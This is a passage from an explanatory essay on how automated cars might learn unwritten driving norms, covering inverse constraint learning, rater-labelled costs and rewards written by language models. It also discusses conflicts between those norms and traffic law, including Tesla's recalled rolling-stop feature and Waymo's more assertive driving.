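With an entropy bonus, the learner has some chance of visiting any state, and the expert has some chance of visiting any state outside the tube. The inferred cost is infinite inside the tube, where $\rho_E$ is zero, and finite everywhere else. One exact round of inference therefore forbids the whole tube and nothing else. Real drivers do not visit every safe state, so in practice a program may forbid some safe states too.

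Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that rolls forward at 0.6 units per second toward a round obstacle, while disturbances push it by up to 0.6 in each direction. An agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5, and a less agile one by only 0.7. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can back away at 0.9, which is faster than any disturbance can push it forward. The less agile car can back away at only 0.1, so a disturbance can carry it into the obstacle.

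They calculated the tube for each car, then inferred constraints from about 200 demonstrations per car. The inferred sets resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger set. The result comes from one simple system, but it suggests why the effect was easy to overlook. Researchers often test these methods on agile robots, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same.

For the same vehicle, the tube is arguably more useful than the failure set because it shows when to act. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) give tailgating as an example of a failure that is hard to define formally. They used inferred constraints to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trained a filter that changes a controller's actions only when necessary. In four simulated systems, the filter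 outperformed two earlier methods and came close to one trained with the true labels.

### A following distance that contains a reaction time

An inferred cost can stop holding when the learner's vehicle differs from the demonstrator's. Suppose a car and the truck ahead are both traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and brake equally well. If the truck brakes hard, the car takes the same distance to brake, plus the distance it covers before its own brakes come on. The smallest safe gap is therefore speed times reaction time, which is 37.5 m for a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and 7.5 m for an automated system that reacts in 0.3 seconds.

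Any gap under 37.5 m is inside the tube for the human driver. A program that learns from careful drivers will forbid such gaps, and the recordings don't reveal that the whole 37.5 m comes from the driver's reaction time.

Treating the driver's whole tube as a hard constraint makes the automated car keep even further back. When the truck is already slower than the car, the human driver needs more than 37.5 m. If the truck starts braking, the gap the driver needs grows during the 0.3 seconds before the automated car responds. To stay outside the human's tube throughout, the automated car has to start 45 m behind the truck, six times the distance it needs. Qadri and colleagues derive the general result that a constraint from a less agile system makes a more agile one overcautious, because the more agile system must also avoid every state from which it would inevitably enter the forbidden set.

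Transfer from an agile system to a less agile one works better. If the forbidden set is close to the failure set, a less agile vehicle can learn during training to brake earlier. But this only works for a policy that plans ahead. A controller that only checks whether the current gap exceeds 7.5 m would be dangerous in a vehicle that takes longer to respond.

An engineer might correct the human gap by subtracting 30 m, the difference between the two reaction distances. Whether that is right depends on why drivers leave the gap. The table uses the Highway Code's implied braking rate of 6.7 m/s² and the example truck, whose mirrors are visible only from 45 m back.

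| Reason for the gap at 25 m/s | Driver who reacts in 1.5 s | System that reacts in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| The truck may brake as hard as the car can | 37.5 m | 7.5 m |
| The truck may hit something unseen and stop at once | 84 m | 54 m |
| The truck's driver should be able to see the car | 45 m | 45 m |

Suppose the recordings show a gap of 45 m. If drivers leave it in case the truck brakes, with 7.5 m to spare, an automated car with the same margin needs 15 m. If they leave it to stay visible, the automated car needs all 45 m. Recordings at a single speed fit both explanations. Recordings at several speeds would help distinguish them, because only the braking gap shrinks as traffic slows.

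Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only what all of them avoid. With drivers who react in 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, the tubes at 25 m/s cover gaps below 25, 37.5 and 50 m, so the combined rule forbids gaps below 25 m. This is an improvement, but the rule still depends on the quickest driver's reaction time. Lowering the limit to 7.5 m would require recording a driver who reacts in 0.3 seconds.

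They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on how the vehicle moves. One candidate is the distance that would remain if the truck braked as hard as it could and both vehicles stopped. A human 39.5 m behind the truck and an automated car 9.5 m behind it would both have 2 m left, so the same limit could apply to both. However, the engineer has to choose this feature in advance, and it doesn't cover the mirrors. In a related example from robotics, *ILCL* (2025) taught a robot a logical rule about keeping stable contact, and the robot could still follow it after the slope of the hole in the task changed. Presumably this worked because the rule referred to contact instead of particular positions.

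### Several tasks that share one constraint

The method of Kim and colleagues, which infers one constraint from several tasks with known rewards, also helps distinguish forbidden states from states that some experts had no reason to visit. One driver may avoid a street because it is out of the way, but if another driver's route goes through it, the shared constraint cannot forbid it.

Identifying the true constraint exactly would take a lot of data. The condition Kim and colleagues prove requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each policy must be optimal and limited by the constraint. On a seven-by-seven grid with four actions, that means 196 experts. They consider exact identification too strong a goal and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Given enough tasks, the learner will on average be nearly as safe as the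 experts on new tasks and earn nearly as much reward. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the task length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

One experiment tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

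This remedy doesn't remove the reaction time from a learned following distance. Kim and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same dynamics, and commuters, tourists and delivery drivers all have human reflexes. Qadri and colleagues note that their result also holds for several tasks, so better coverage only makes the inferred set match the human tube more closely.

### A safe set without known rewards

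*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) infers constraints without knowing the demonstrators' rewards, since nobody knows the reward functions of real drivers. It also shows why engineers cannot always replace a shared constraint with a shared penalty. On the short-wall grid, suppose that two agents may each enter the gap in a quarter of their runs, and that one loses 1 point per step while the other loses 2. The first agent will mix the two routes only if the penalty is exactly 4, and the second only if it is exactly 8, so no single penalty explains the behavior of both.

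Their method accepts any policy $\pi$ whose average features, $\mathbf f(\pi)$, are a mixture of those of the demonstrated policies $\pi_i$:

$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

If every cost is a weighted sum of the features, a policy whose expected features are a weighted average of the demonstrations' expected features has a cost that is the same average of their costs. Each demonstration is within budget, so the policy is too. The demonstrations have to be safe but needn't be optimal. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

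The guarantee depends on having the right features. Suppose one driver stays 50 m behind the vehicle ahead at 25 m/s and another stays 20 m behind at 10 m/s, so both have a headway of two seconds. If the only features are speed and gap, the averages across the two drivers are 17.5 m/s and 35 m. A car that spends half its time 20 m behind a truck at 25 m/s and the other half 50 m behind one at 10 m/s has the same averages, so it would count as a match even though its headway at the higher speed is only 0.8 seconds. To rule this out, the engineer needs to include a feature for short headways, which requires knowing roughly what the norm is about.

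The driving tests used a simulated four-way intersection and artificial demonstrations. In one transfer test, the program learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight. In another, it learned among very defensive drivers and then had to drive among very aggressive ones. It kept violations low in both, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high reward. When it could not find a policy inside the safe set, it fell back on a controller that stopped before the intersection and stayed there. This counts as safe in the test, but other drivers would hardly recognize it as a norm.

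Ordinary IRL usually avoided crashes in these tests but ignored speed limits and following distances when they conflicted with the reward. An idealized form of imitation, which reused the best demonstrated policy, did better than the new method on familiar tasks, but it did much worse at driving straight on and became unsafe in aggressive traffic.

Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of what experts have done can perform very badly on a new task. The objection also applies to an automated car with quick reactions. If no recorded driver kept a short gap, the safe set excludes short gaps, even if they would be safe for this car.

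### Changing the reward after learning the constraint

Yue and colleagues gave two methods the known reward, then compared inferring a separate cost with inferring a correction to add to the reward. This is almost exactly the comparison needed to settle whether a separate cost is better than an inferred reward.

An inferred correction can fail in the same way as a penalty of 5 on the grid with the long wall. If the rewards change, the forbidden route can become worth taking despite the correction, whereas a hard constraint would still rule it out.

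In four gridworlds, Yue and colleagues increased the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. The inferred corrections led to unsafe policies in the new environments, while the inferred costs kept the agent safe. The corrections were quicker to learn, and in theory need fewer samples by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9. The safety result is good evidence for inferring separate costs when the reward will change, though the simpler corrections may be enough when it won't.

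The safety guarantee covers only actions that are both forbidden and tempting in the old and new environments, so it would not keep the car off the hard shoulder. It also requires a hard constraint. With a soft one, changes in the dynamics can offset the inferred cost, although changes in the reward do less damage to that cost than to a correction.

Safety doesn't imply good performance, either. In the following-distance example, the automated car avoids collisions but wastes 37.5 m of road. Yue and colleagues bound the reward a transferred cost can lose, but the bound weakens as the dynamics diverge and assumes that the true constraint stays the same.

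Inferred rewards can also fail to hold when the dynamics change. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the reward can be any function, one inferred in one environment is not guaranteed to hold under even slightly different dynamics and arbitrary constraints. Restricting the possible rewards can solve this. In experiments with sets of ten dynamics, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that methods that learned from only one of them increasingly stalled as the set became more diverse. When all ten were equivalent, it made no difference which ones the demonstrations came from. For driving, this is a reason to record vans, motorcycles and loaded trucks as well as cars.

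### Drivers who break the norm

The theorem about the tube assumes that experts never enter it, but real drivers do. Drivers in Cosgrove's sample followed other cars by an average of 1.14 seconds, which is 28.5 m at 25 m/s. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 37.5 m. Most of these drivers don't crash, because the vehicle ahead rarely brakes at full force without warning, but the tube is calculated for the case where it does.

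A limit learned from these drivers would therefore reflect the risk they accept. The learned gap of 28.5 m is almost four times what the automated car needs if the truck brakes hard, and about half what it needs if the truck stops instantly.

Bad demonstrations affect the two remedies differently. In Lindner and colleagues' method, a single tailgater enlarges the safe set. If the careful drivers spend at most 9% of their time close behind trucks and one tailgater spends 40%, the set can include policies that spend up to 40%. For a single task, Kim and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will be about as safe as the expert, so if the expert often breaks the norm, the learner may too. When they added random noise to the experts' actions, the program did not recover the true constraint exactly, but the learner earned more reward than the experts and was just as safe. Random mistakes are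 an easier test than a shared habit, because if most drivers follow trucks too closely, more recordings will only show more of the same habit.

Experts can also be too cautious. Yang and Sibai point out that if an expert departs from the expected behavior for reasons unrelated to safety, the program will forbid some safe states. Liu and colleagues wrote in their benchmark paper that it was unclear how to adapt methods that learn rewards from imperfect demonstrations so that they learn constraints. Three years later, Yue and colleagues still listed learning from imperfect experts as future work.

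### When the norm itself changes

Suppose drivers in one city keep two seconds behind trucks and drivers in another keep one. A cost that forbids only what all of them avoid sets a one-second minimum in both cities, while a cost learned from their average behavior may suit neither. The program could learn a separate rule for each city if the state includes the city, but it would still have no basis for a rule in a third.

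The closest experiment is Lindner and colleagues' test with aggressive drivers, but it changed only the other cars' behavior. The learner had to obey the same constraints as before. A car that moves to another region may face changes in both other drivers' behavior and the constraints. It would need new demonstrations, or somebody who could say which of the old norms still applied.

Automated cars may change the traffic they learned from. To the learner, other drivers are part of the environment's dynamics. If people find out that automated cars always brake for them, they may cut into gaps they would have left alone in front of a human driver. A constraint learned from older recordings would then apply to traffic that no longer exists.

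Keeping the old norm would also waste more road capacity as the number of automated cars grows. At 25 m/s, a lane of 4.5 m cars with gaps of 37.5 m carries about 2,100 cars an hour. With gaps of 7.5 m it could carry 7,500, but nobody would be able to merge. Later recordings might not show the waste. If they include automated cars that learned their gaps from people, a program could infer a human reaction time from those gaps, even though the cars react in 0.3 seconds.

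## Can people or language models state the norms directly?

A cost function inferred from recordings reflects how people drive, including their bad habits. Drivers who follow trucks too closely may still disapprove when another car does it, so an engineer could ask people to judge driving instead of inferring the cost from how they drive. The engineer could also have a language model write the rule, since its training text includes plenty of advice about driving. Researchers can also have people negotiate in a game, score the encounters, and look for what the successful ones have in common.

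### From a verdict on a drive to a cost for each step

Judging a drive is often easier than writing a rule for it. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be acceptable at low speed, but it may not be acceptable to leave the lane by the same amount on a clear road at high speed, or in bad weather. An engineer can measure the time spent outside the lane, but no fixed cost and limit would suit both cases. A person watching the drive can still label it safe or unsafe.

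The label doesn't reveal which moment was at fault, so the method trains a neural network to work that out. The network gives each step $t$ a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the drive is acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable})=p_0\,p_1\cdots p_{T-1}.$$

Training adjusts the factors until the products match the labels. Steps that are equally common in accepted and rejected drives end up with factors near 1, while steps that occur mainly in rejected drives get much lower factors. The cost of a step is $-\ln p_t$. These costs add up along the drive, so ordinary constrained training can use them.

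Suppose the network gives a careful swerve around a pothole a factor of 0.97 and a swerve at high speed a factor of 0.2. Their costs are 0.03 and 1.61. If the engineer wants 90% of drives to be acceptable, the budget is $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.105$. A car can make three careful swerves per drive within this budget, but only one fast swerve in about 15 drives.

The engineer chooses the 90%, and the network learns both what people object to and how much of it they tolerate. According to Low and colleagues, an earlier method from *Safety through feedback in constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) also learns costs from feedback on whole trajectories but must be given the tolerance in advance. The newer network also keeps a running summary of the drive and passes it to the policy, so the cost can depend on the past. In principle, it could learn a rule such as waiting a minute behind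 a broken-down van. But if its inputs don't include the pothole or the weather, it can't distinguish an acceptable swerve from an unacceptable one.

The budget is stricter than the engineer intended, which errs on the side of safety. For numerical reasons, the method caps the cost of a single step at 7. A budget of 0.105 therefore allows an otherwise faultless drive with one step at that cap only 1.5% of the time, although the engineer was willing to accept 10%.

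A more worrying assumption is that a drive, once unacceptable, stays unacceptable. Nothing the car does afterwards can make the label worse, so training does little to assign a cost to those later actions. A car that has already cut off one driver may therefore incur little extra cost for cutting off another.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, none of which involved road traffic. They used a known cost function to label the runs, accepting those with a total cost of at most 25, but didn't give the method the function or the limit. The trained agents' average cost was below 25 in all 12 tasks. When a simpler network estimated the cost and the limit directly, the average was above 25 in seven tasks. Chirra and colleagues' method, which was given the limit, exceeded it in one of the eight tasks where the two methods could be compared.

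Not knowing the cost reduced the reward in some tasks. The half-cheetah, for example, earned 21% less than an agent trained with the true cost. An average below the limit of 25 doesn't show that 90% of runs were acceptable. In one task the average was 24.7, so a large share of runs could have gone over.

### The work of labeling, and raters who disagree

Training took about 2,600 to 8,800 labeled runs per task, on top of the labeled data used to prepare the network. If each run were a one-minute drive watched in real time, labeling would take 44 to 147 hours. With 1,000 labeled runs, or about 17 hours, the average cost still stayed below the limit in every task, though the walker earned a quarter less reward. The method reduces the labeling needed by selecting the runs where its estimate is least certain. When Low and colleagues chose the 1,000 runs at random, the average cost exceeded the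 limit in two tasks.

These figures assume a label every 5 or 20 steps, as in the main experiments. Such frequent labels narrow down when a run became unacceptable. With only one label at the end of each run, the method exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, even with 5,000 labeled runs. Human raters would therefore probably need to mark roughly when a drive went wrong, which is more work than judging the whole drive acceptable or not.

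Low and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random to imitate unreliable raters. The table gives the average cost of agents trained with 1,000 labeled runs and the same limit of 25.

| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a speed limit | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
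| Ant running between boundaries | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| Car running between boundaries | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The description of the method as robust to moderate noise is fair for three of the tasks, but the hopper exceeded the limit with only 5% of labels wrong.

Real raters also disagree because some are more cautious than others. Suppose 60% of raters accept a gap of 1.5 seconds behind a truck. A network trained on all their labels should predict a 0.6 probability of acceptance, which gives a cost of 0.51, almost five times the budget. The car would have to keep a gap that about 90% of raters accept, so the most cautious raters would largely determine the rule. With more labels, the disagreement could be estimated more precisely, but someone would still have to decide whose standard should count.

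In one small experiment by Low and colleagues, a person watched 100 runs of the half-cheetah for each of three training sessions and judged whether the robot fell within 150 steps. The trained robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 for Chirra and colleagues' method and 10 for the simpler network. This is encouraging, but 30 runs is a small sample, and a fall is easier to recognize than a short gap behind a truck. At 25 m/s, a rater would have to distinguish 37.5 m from 50 m to tell a 1.5-second gap from a 2-second one.

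A yes-or-no label also doesn't distinguish minor faults from serious ones. Human ratings can preserve differences of degree, as Waymo's rated paths do. Low and colleagues suggest graded labels for future work.

### Rewards written by language models

*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to write the reward for a simulated car. At the start of each training stage, one model sets an objective. A second model proposes reward terms and their ranges, and a third turns them into code, while others choose which traffic conditions the car should practice in.

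The system produces several rewards in parallel and trains a policy with each. It then tests each policy in the hardest conditions from its training. One model scores video clips of the tests. Another compares these scores with statistics on the car's performance and picks the best reward and policy as the starting point for the next stage. The models that write the next reward receive the test results, images from the videos and a record of their earlier work.

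The tasks were overtaking, merging from a ramp and crossing intersections without traffic lights, all in the simulator CARLA. Peng and colleagues report that their system outperformed earlier methods in simulation and worked in experiments with real hardware. But they measure a reward's quality by how often the car completes its task. A car that tailgates trucks without crashing can still score well on this measure, as it can on the driving benchmarks.

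Other models do most of the checking. A human expert steps in when a proposed reward term needs a quantity that the simulator's code does not yet provide, such as the type of vehicle ahead. If the expert decides that the quantity is available and useful, they add it to the code. The expert is checking the term's inputs, so the term itself can still be wrong.

Writing several rewards in parallel protects against random mistakes. If each of four rewards had an independent 20% chance of containing a bad rule, all four would contain one only 0.16% of the time. Shared mistakes are harder to catch. A model that treats a short gap as a sign of confident driving might favor short gaps in all four rewards, and a similar model might then give the resulting clips high scores.

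Even a correct rule about trucks would not work in this system as described. The policy's inputs include the relative position, speed and heading of the surrounding vehicles, but not their type. If the expert added vehicle type to the reward, the car would lose points for short gaps behind some vehicles but not others, and it would have no direct way to tell which were trucks. It would probably learn a compromise distance for all vehicles.

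Written code has an advantage over a neural network's cost because an engineer can read it and test it on recorded driving before training begins. A language model could easily propose a rule like the 80 km/h limit for heavy traffic considered earlier, and a test on the Michigan recordings would show that most drivers break it. Such a test can't prove a rule right or wrong, since drivers also break good rules, but a rule that almost everyone breaks is worth rechecking.

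### Three principles from a crossing game

Language models can give sensible advice about considerate driving but may not follow it themselves. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, using a game developed at Tsinghua University. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that cross. The players can only speed up or slow down, and an encounter lasts about six seconds.

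Each player starts with 50 points, loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, and gains 50 for crossing first. If they collide, both lose their scores, and the pedestrian has 150 points deducted and the vehicle 100. The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 participants.

They then had five language models take over from a human player for two seconds at 6,924 moments in the recordings. With only a description of the game, three models increased the predicted risk of collision without becoming more likely to cross first. A fourth increased both the risk and its chance of crossing first, and the fifth reduced both. Asking the models to predict the other player's intentions before acting hardly helped. They chose small models to mimic the limited time people have to decide. Larger models might do better.

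Yang and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful human encounters to find out what the models lacked. They identified three principles, which they call outcome predictability, value alignment and advantage awareness.

Outcome predictability means that both players can tell early on who will go first. A neural network takes the last second of movement and estimates the probability $p_i$ of each outcome: the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first, or they collide. The uncertainty at that moment is the entropy,

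$$h=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1.58 when all three outcomes are equally likely. The researchers add this up over time and use a total of 5.27 to separate the best encounters from the rest. That threshold suits encounters of about six seconds. In a merge lasting 15 seconds, the total would reach 5.8 even if one outcome had a probability of 94% throughout, so a fairly clear merge would count as a deadlock.

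Value alignment means that one player claims priority and the other gives way. To measure it, Yang and colleagues use social value orientation, an angle from psychology that runs here from 0° for a selfish player to 90° for an altruistic one. They calculate it from the players' speeds, doubling the pedestrian's to make them comparable. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the players' average speeds so far, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the amounts by which their current speeds exceed the typical speed. Their formula for the first player then simplifies to

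$$\tan\theta_1=e^{\,m_2-m_1-u_1},$$

and the second player's angle follows by swapping the subscripts. In good encounters, the two angles add up to about 90°.

Two such angles add up to 90° when their tangents multiply to 1. Here the product is $e^{-(u_1+u_2)}$, which equals 1 when one player exceeds the typical speed by as much as the other falls short of it. This is a reasonable sign that one is going ahead and the other is yielding, but it is weak evidence of their values. If both players travel at the typical speed, their angles also add up to 90°, even when they are about to collide.

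Advantage awareness means that the player with the better position takes priority. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds and found that players with a head start were more likely to cross first. The vehicle also tended to go first when starting conditions were equal, which they attribute to its smaller collision penalty. They therefore instruct the language model to be more assertive as the vehicle and more cautious as the pedestrian. This advice makes sense under the game's scoring, but on a real road, the pedestrian's greater risk of injury is a reason for the driver to take more care.

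### What the fourfold gain measures

Yang and colleagues put the three principles into the models' instructions, including the thresholds and the current measurements. Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate one model's decisions under each set of instructions. Then 24 new participants played against these networks. With the principles, the network and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as with the plain description of the game, and 43% more than the average for human pairs. The human partners also scored more with this version than with any other.

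The fourfold gain is large mainly because the plain description was a weak baseline. Another version added one sentence telling the model to fear collisions more than it wanted to get across. The principles beat that version by only 12%, so the added sentence was enough to produce most of the improvement. In the tests on recorded encounters, however, the added sentence made the models less likely than people to cross first, while with the principles most of them crossed first about as often as people did.

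The 43% advantage over human pairs depends heavily on the penalty for collisions. Suppose a pair scores 120 points when it avoids a collision and loses 250 when it doesn't. If it collides in one of every ten encounters, it averages 83 points, and eliminating collisions would raise that average by 45%. If the penalty were half as large, the increase would be only 26%. The human pairs may also be a low standard because participants' pay depended on their final ranking, so a player could benefit from a partner's low score.

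The researchers also trained networks to imitate the human players directly. These all scored lower than the network with the principles. The one trained only on the best encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range, and Yang and colleagues suggest this is because it never learned to recover from a bad start. They conclude that imitation alone is not enough to learn the norms. Their result is evidence against copying people's actions, but the experiment didn't test methods that infer a cost from demonstrations. The principles came from the same recordings, sorted by score. The scores served the same purpose as raters' labels in the method of Low and colleagues, and on a real road somebody would have to supply them.

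In another experiment, Yang and colleagues turned the principles into terms in a reinforcement learning reward. The agent lost points when the accumulated uncertainty exceeded 5.27 or the two angles did not add up to 90°. Its collision probability settled at about 5%, compared with 15% for an agent trained on the task reward alone. But the new reward also doubled the weight on predicted collisions and added a term for the two players' combined score, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the principles.

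The game leaves out much of what matters on a road. The players can't steer or make eye contact, nobody is waiting behind them, and no law gives either of them the right of way. The vehicle's top speed is 22 km/h, and players lose points in a collision instead of getting hurt. The principles could still be useful at a ramp or on a narrow street, once researchers had measured new thresholds there. They offer little help with the gap behind a truck, because the car and the truck aren't competing over who goes first.

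## Which unwritten norms should a car follow when they conflict with the law?

In the crossing game, no law gave either player the right of way. Real roads have laws, and unwritten norms relate to them in different ways. Some norms require more than the law does, such as leaving extra room behind a truck. Others interpret the law, such as norms about what speed is reasonable in heavy traffic. Others break it, such as rolling slowly past a stop sign or speeding with the flow of traffic.

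A program that learns from recordings treats all of these norms alike. Suppose careful drivers roll through 60% of empty intersections with stop signs, and a learner trained without costs rolls through all of them. With the method of Baert and colleagues, the multiplier on rolling rises until the learner rolls through only 60%. The car then matches the drivers it learned from, but it breaks the law at a rate nobody chose. Scobee and Sastry's method would drop the constraint against rolling, because some demonstrations violate it.

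### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla once deliberately programmed such a norm, the rolling stop, into Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with NHTSA, an October 2020 update let cars with a test version of FSD go through all-way stops, where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping.

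The car did this only if seven conditions held. The driver had turned the function on, the intersection was an all-way stop, the car was traveling below 5.6 mph, and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility also had to be sufficient, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise the car came to a complete stop.

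Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function, then decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software. An update due in early February would disable the function. Tesla estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect, because the function was working as designed. The recall filing cites a possible increase in the risk of collision, although Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

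Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Claims Journal, 2022). He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. He understated the permitted speed, but there is a reasonable argument on his side. A full stop gives a human driver time to look both ways, while cameras on all sides of a car cover both directions at once. At 5.6 mph, a system that reacts in 0.3 seconds can stop within about 1.2 m, while a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 4.2 m. The duty to stop may therefore include an allowance for human limits, just as the gap behind a truck includes an allowance for reaction time.

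Two of the conditions were met whenever the software detected nobody, so failing to detect a cyclist could let the car roll through the stop sign. A car that always stops gives its software at least another second to notice the cyclist. The condition about other cars also covered only moving ones. Read literally, it would let the Tesla roll ahead of a driver already waiting at another stop sign.

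Rolling through at 5.6 mph saves only 1.25 seconds for a car that brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², plus any time it would have spent standing still. If a collision counts as a million seconds of delay, as it did for the car behind the broken-down van, rolling is worthwhile only when it causes fewer than one extra collision in 800,000 stops. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2.4 million rolling stops without a collision, or 45 for each recalled car. Tesla's customers may well have made that many, but the filing doesn't include a count, so the clean record is hard to interpret.

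### Investigations since the recall

NHTSA opened a broader investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Most reports concerned cars that entered intersections on a red light or moved into an opposing lane. By December, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), complaints had risen from 44 to 62.

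NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect includes any response to signals, signs or lane markings that may constitute a traffic violation, so a violation can count as a possible defect even if nobody crashes, as with the rolling stops. NHTSA does not attribute the red-light incidents to a cost function or a deliberate setting, and running red lights is not a norm among careful drivers.

The investigation has moved slowly. Electrek (2026) reported that NHTSA twice extended Tesla's deadline for handing over crash data, from January 19 to March 9, 2026. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to October 2026. It lists an upgrade of a separate investigation into FSD in poor visibility, but no upgrade of this one.

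Speeding is closer to a real norm, and Tesla has offered it as a choice. In October 2025 it reintroduced a driving profile called Mad Max. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) quotes release notes in which Tesla told drivers that more assertive profiles had higher maximum speeds. The trade blog also describes social media videos of cars driving more than 15 mph over the limit and rolling through stop signs. Tesla had already announced in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that later test releases would not contain the rolling-stop function. The videos don't show why the cars rolled through the signs. In general, an engineer can delete a hand-written exception in one update, but can't remove a habit that a network has learned from recordings in the same way.

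NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driving mode and emphasized that the human behind the wheel must obey traffic laws, according to Carrier Management (2025). Tesla's Robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver who could be held to that duty. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, no crashes and an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner's evidence is three videos. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

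School zones are a good test of whether quick reactions justify breaking a speed limit. Suppose a child steps out in front of a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6.7 m/s². From 20 mph, the car stops in 8.7 m. From 30 mph, it is still doing 24 mph after 8.7 m and needs 17.4 m to stop. That is slightly less than the 19.4 m that a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs from 20 mph. The quick reaction roughly makes up for the extra speed, but a car that reacts quickly and also keeps to 20 mph can stop for a child whom the faster car would hit.

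### What excessive caution costs

Driving too cautiously also causes trouble. For *The Halting problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. In an example from the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), a family of four stands at the curb of a residential street, away from any crosswalk. A self-driving car slows down and the adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off too, and they jump back onto the sidewalk.

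Enthusiasts filmed these videos and chose which ones to upload, so the study can show how such failures happen but not how often. Drivers use speed to signal their intentions, according to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), so a car that slows down for safety may also appear to be giving way. Other drivers can also misread a safe following distance once traffic has stopped. Vice describes an example from Brown's research in which two self-driving cars stopped at a red light with a space between them, and a human driver took the space as an invitation to merge.

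A car that always gives way can wait a long time at a busy intersection. Suppose it yields whenever another car reaches an all-way stop at the same moment, and loses 4 seconds each time. If half of its attempts to go result in such a tie, it yields once on average before it can go. If nine out of ten do, it yields nine times on average and waits 36 seconds, as does everybody behind it.

Much of this trouble has little to do with obeying the law. No traffic law requires a car to stop for 11 seconds beside people who are waving it on, or to yield in every tie with another driver. The Conversation describes self-driving cars' tendency to stop in the middle of the road whenever they perceive a problem, which can itself be hazardous. Engineers could correct such behavior without making the car break any law, so it is weak evidence that cars should be allowed to roll through stops or speed.

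Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has been making its cars less deferential. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a product manager there, who says the company wants them to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic. He also gives an example of two rules conflicting, which is nearly the same problem as the broken-down van. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line, as a human would.

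Some of the other behavior Bindley describes is harder to defend. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and one startled a pedestrian when it began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. A resident had heard of a Waymo rolling past a stop sign, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. These individual reports do not show whether Waymos now break the law more often.

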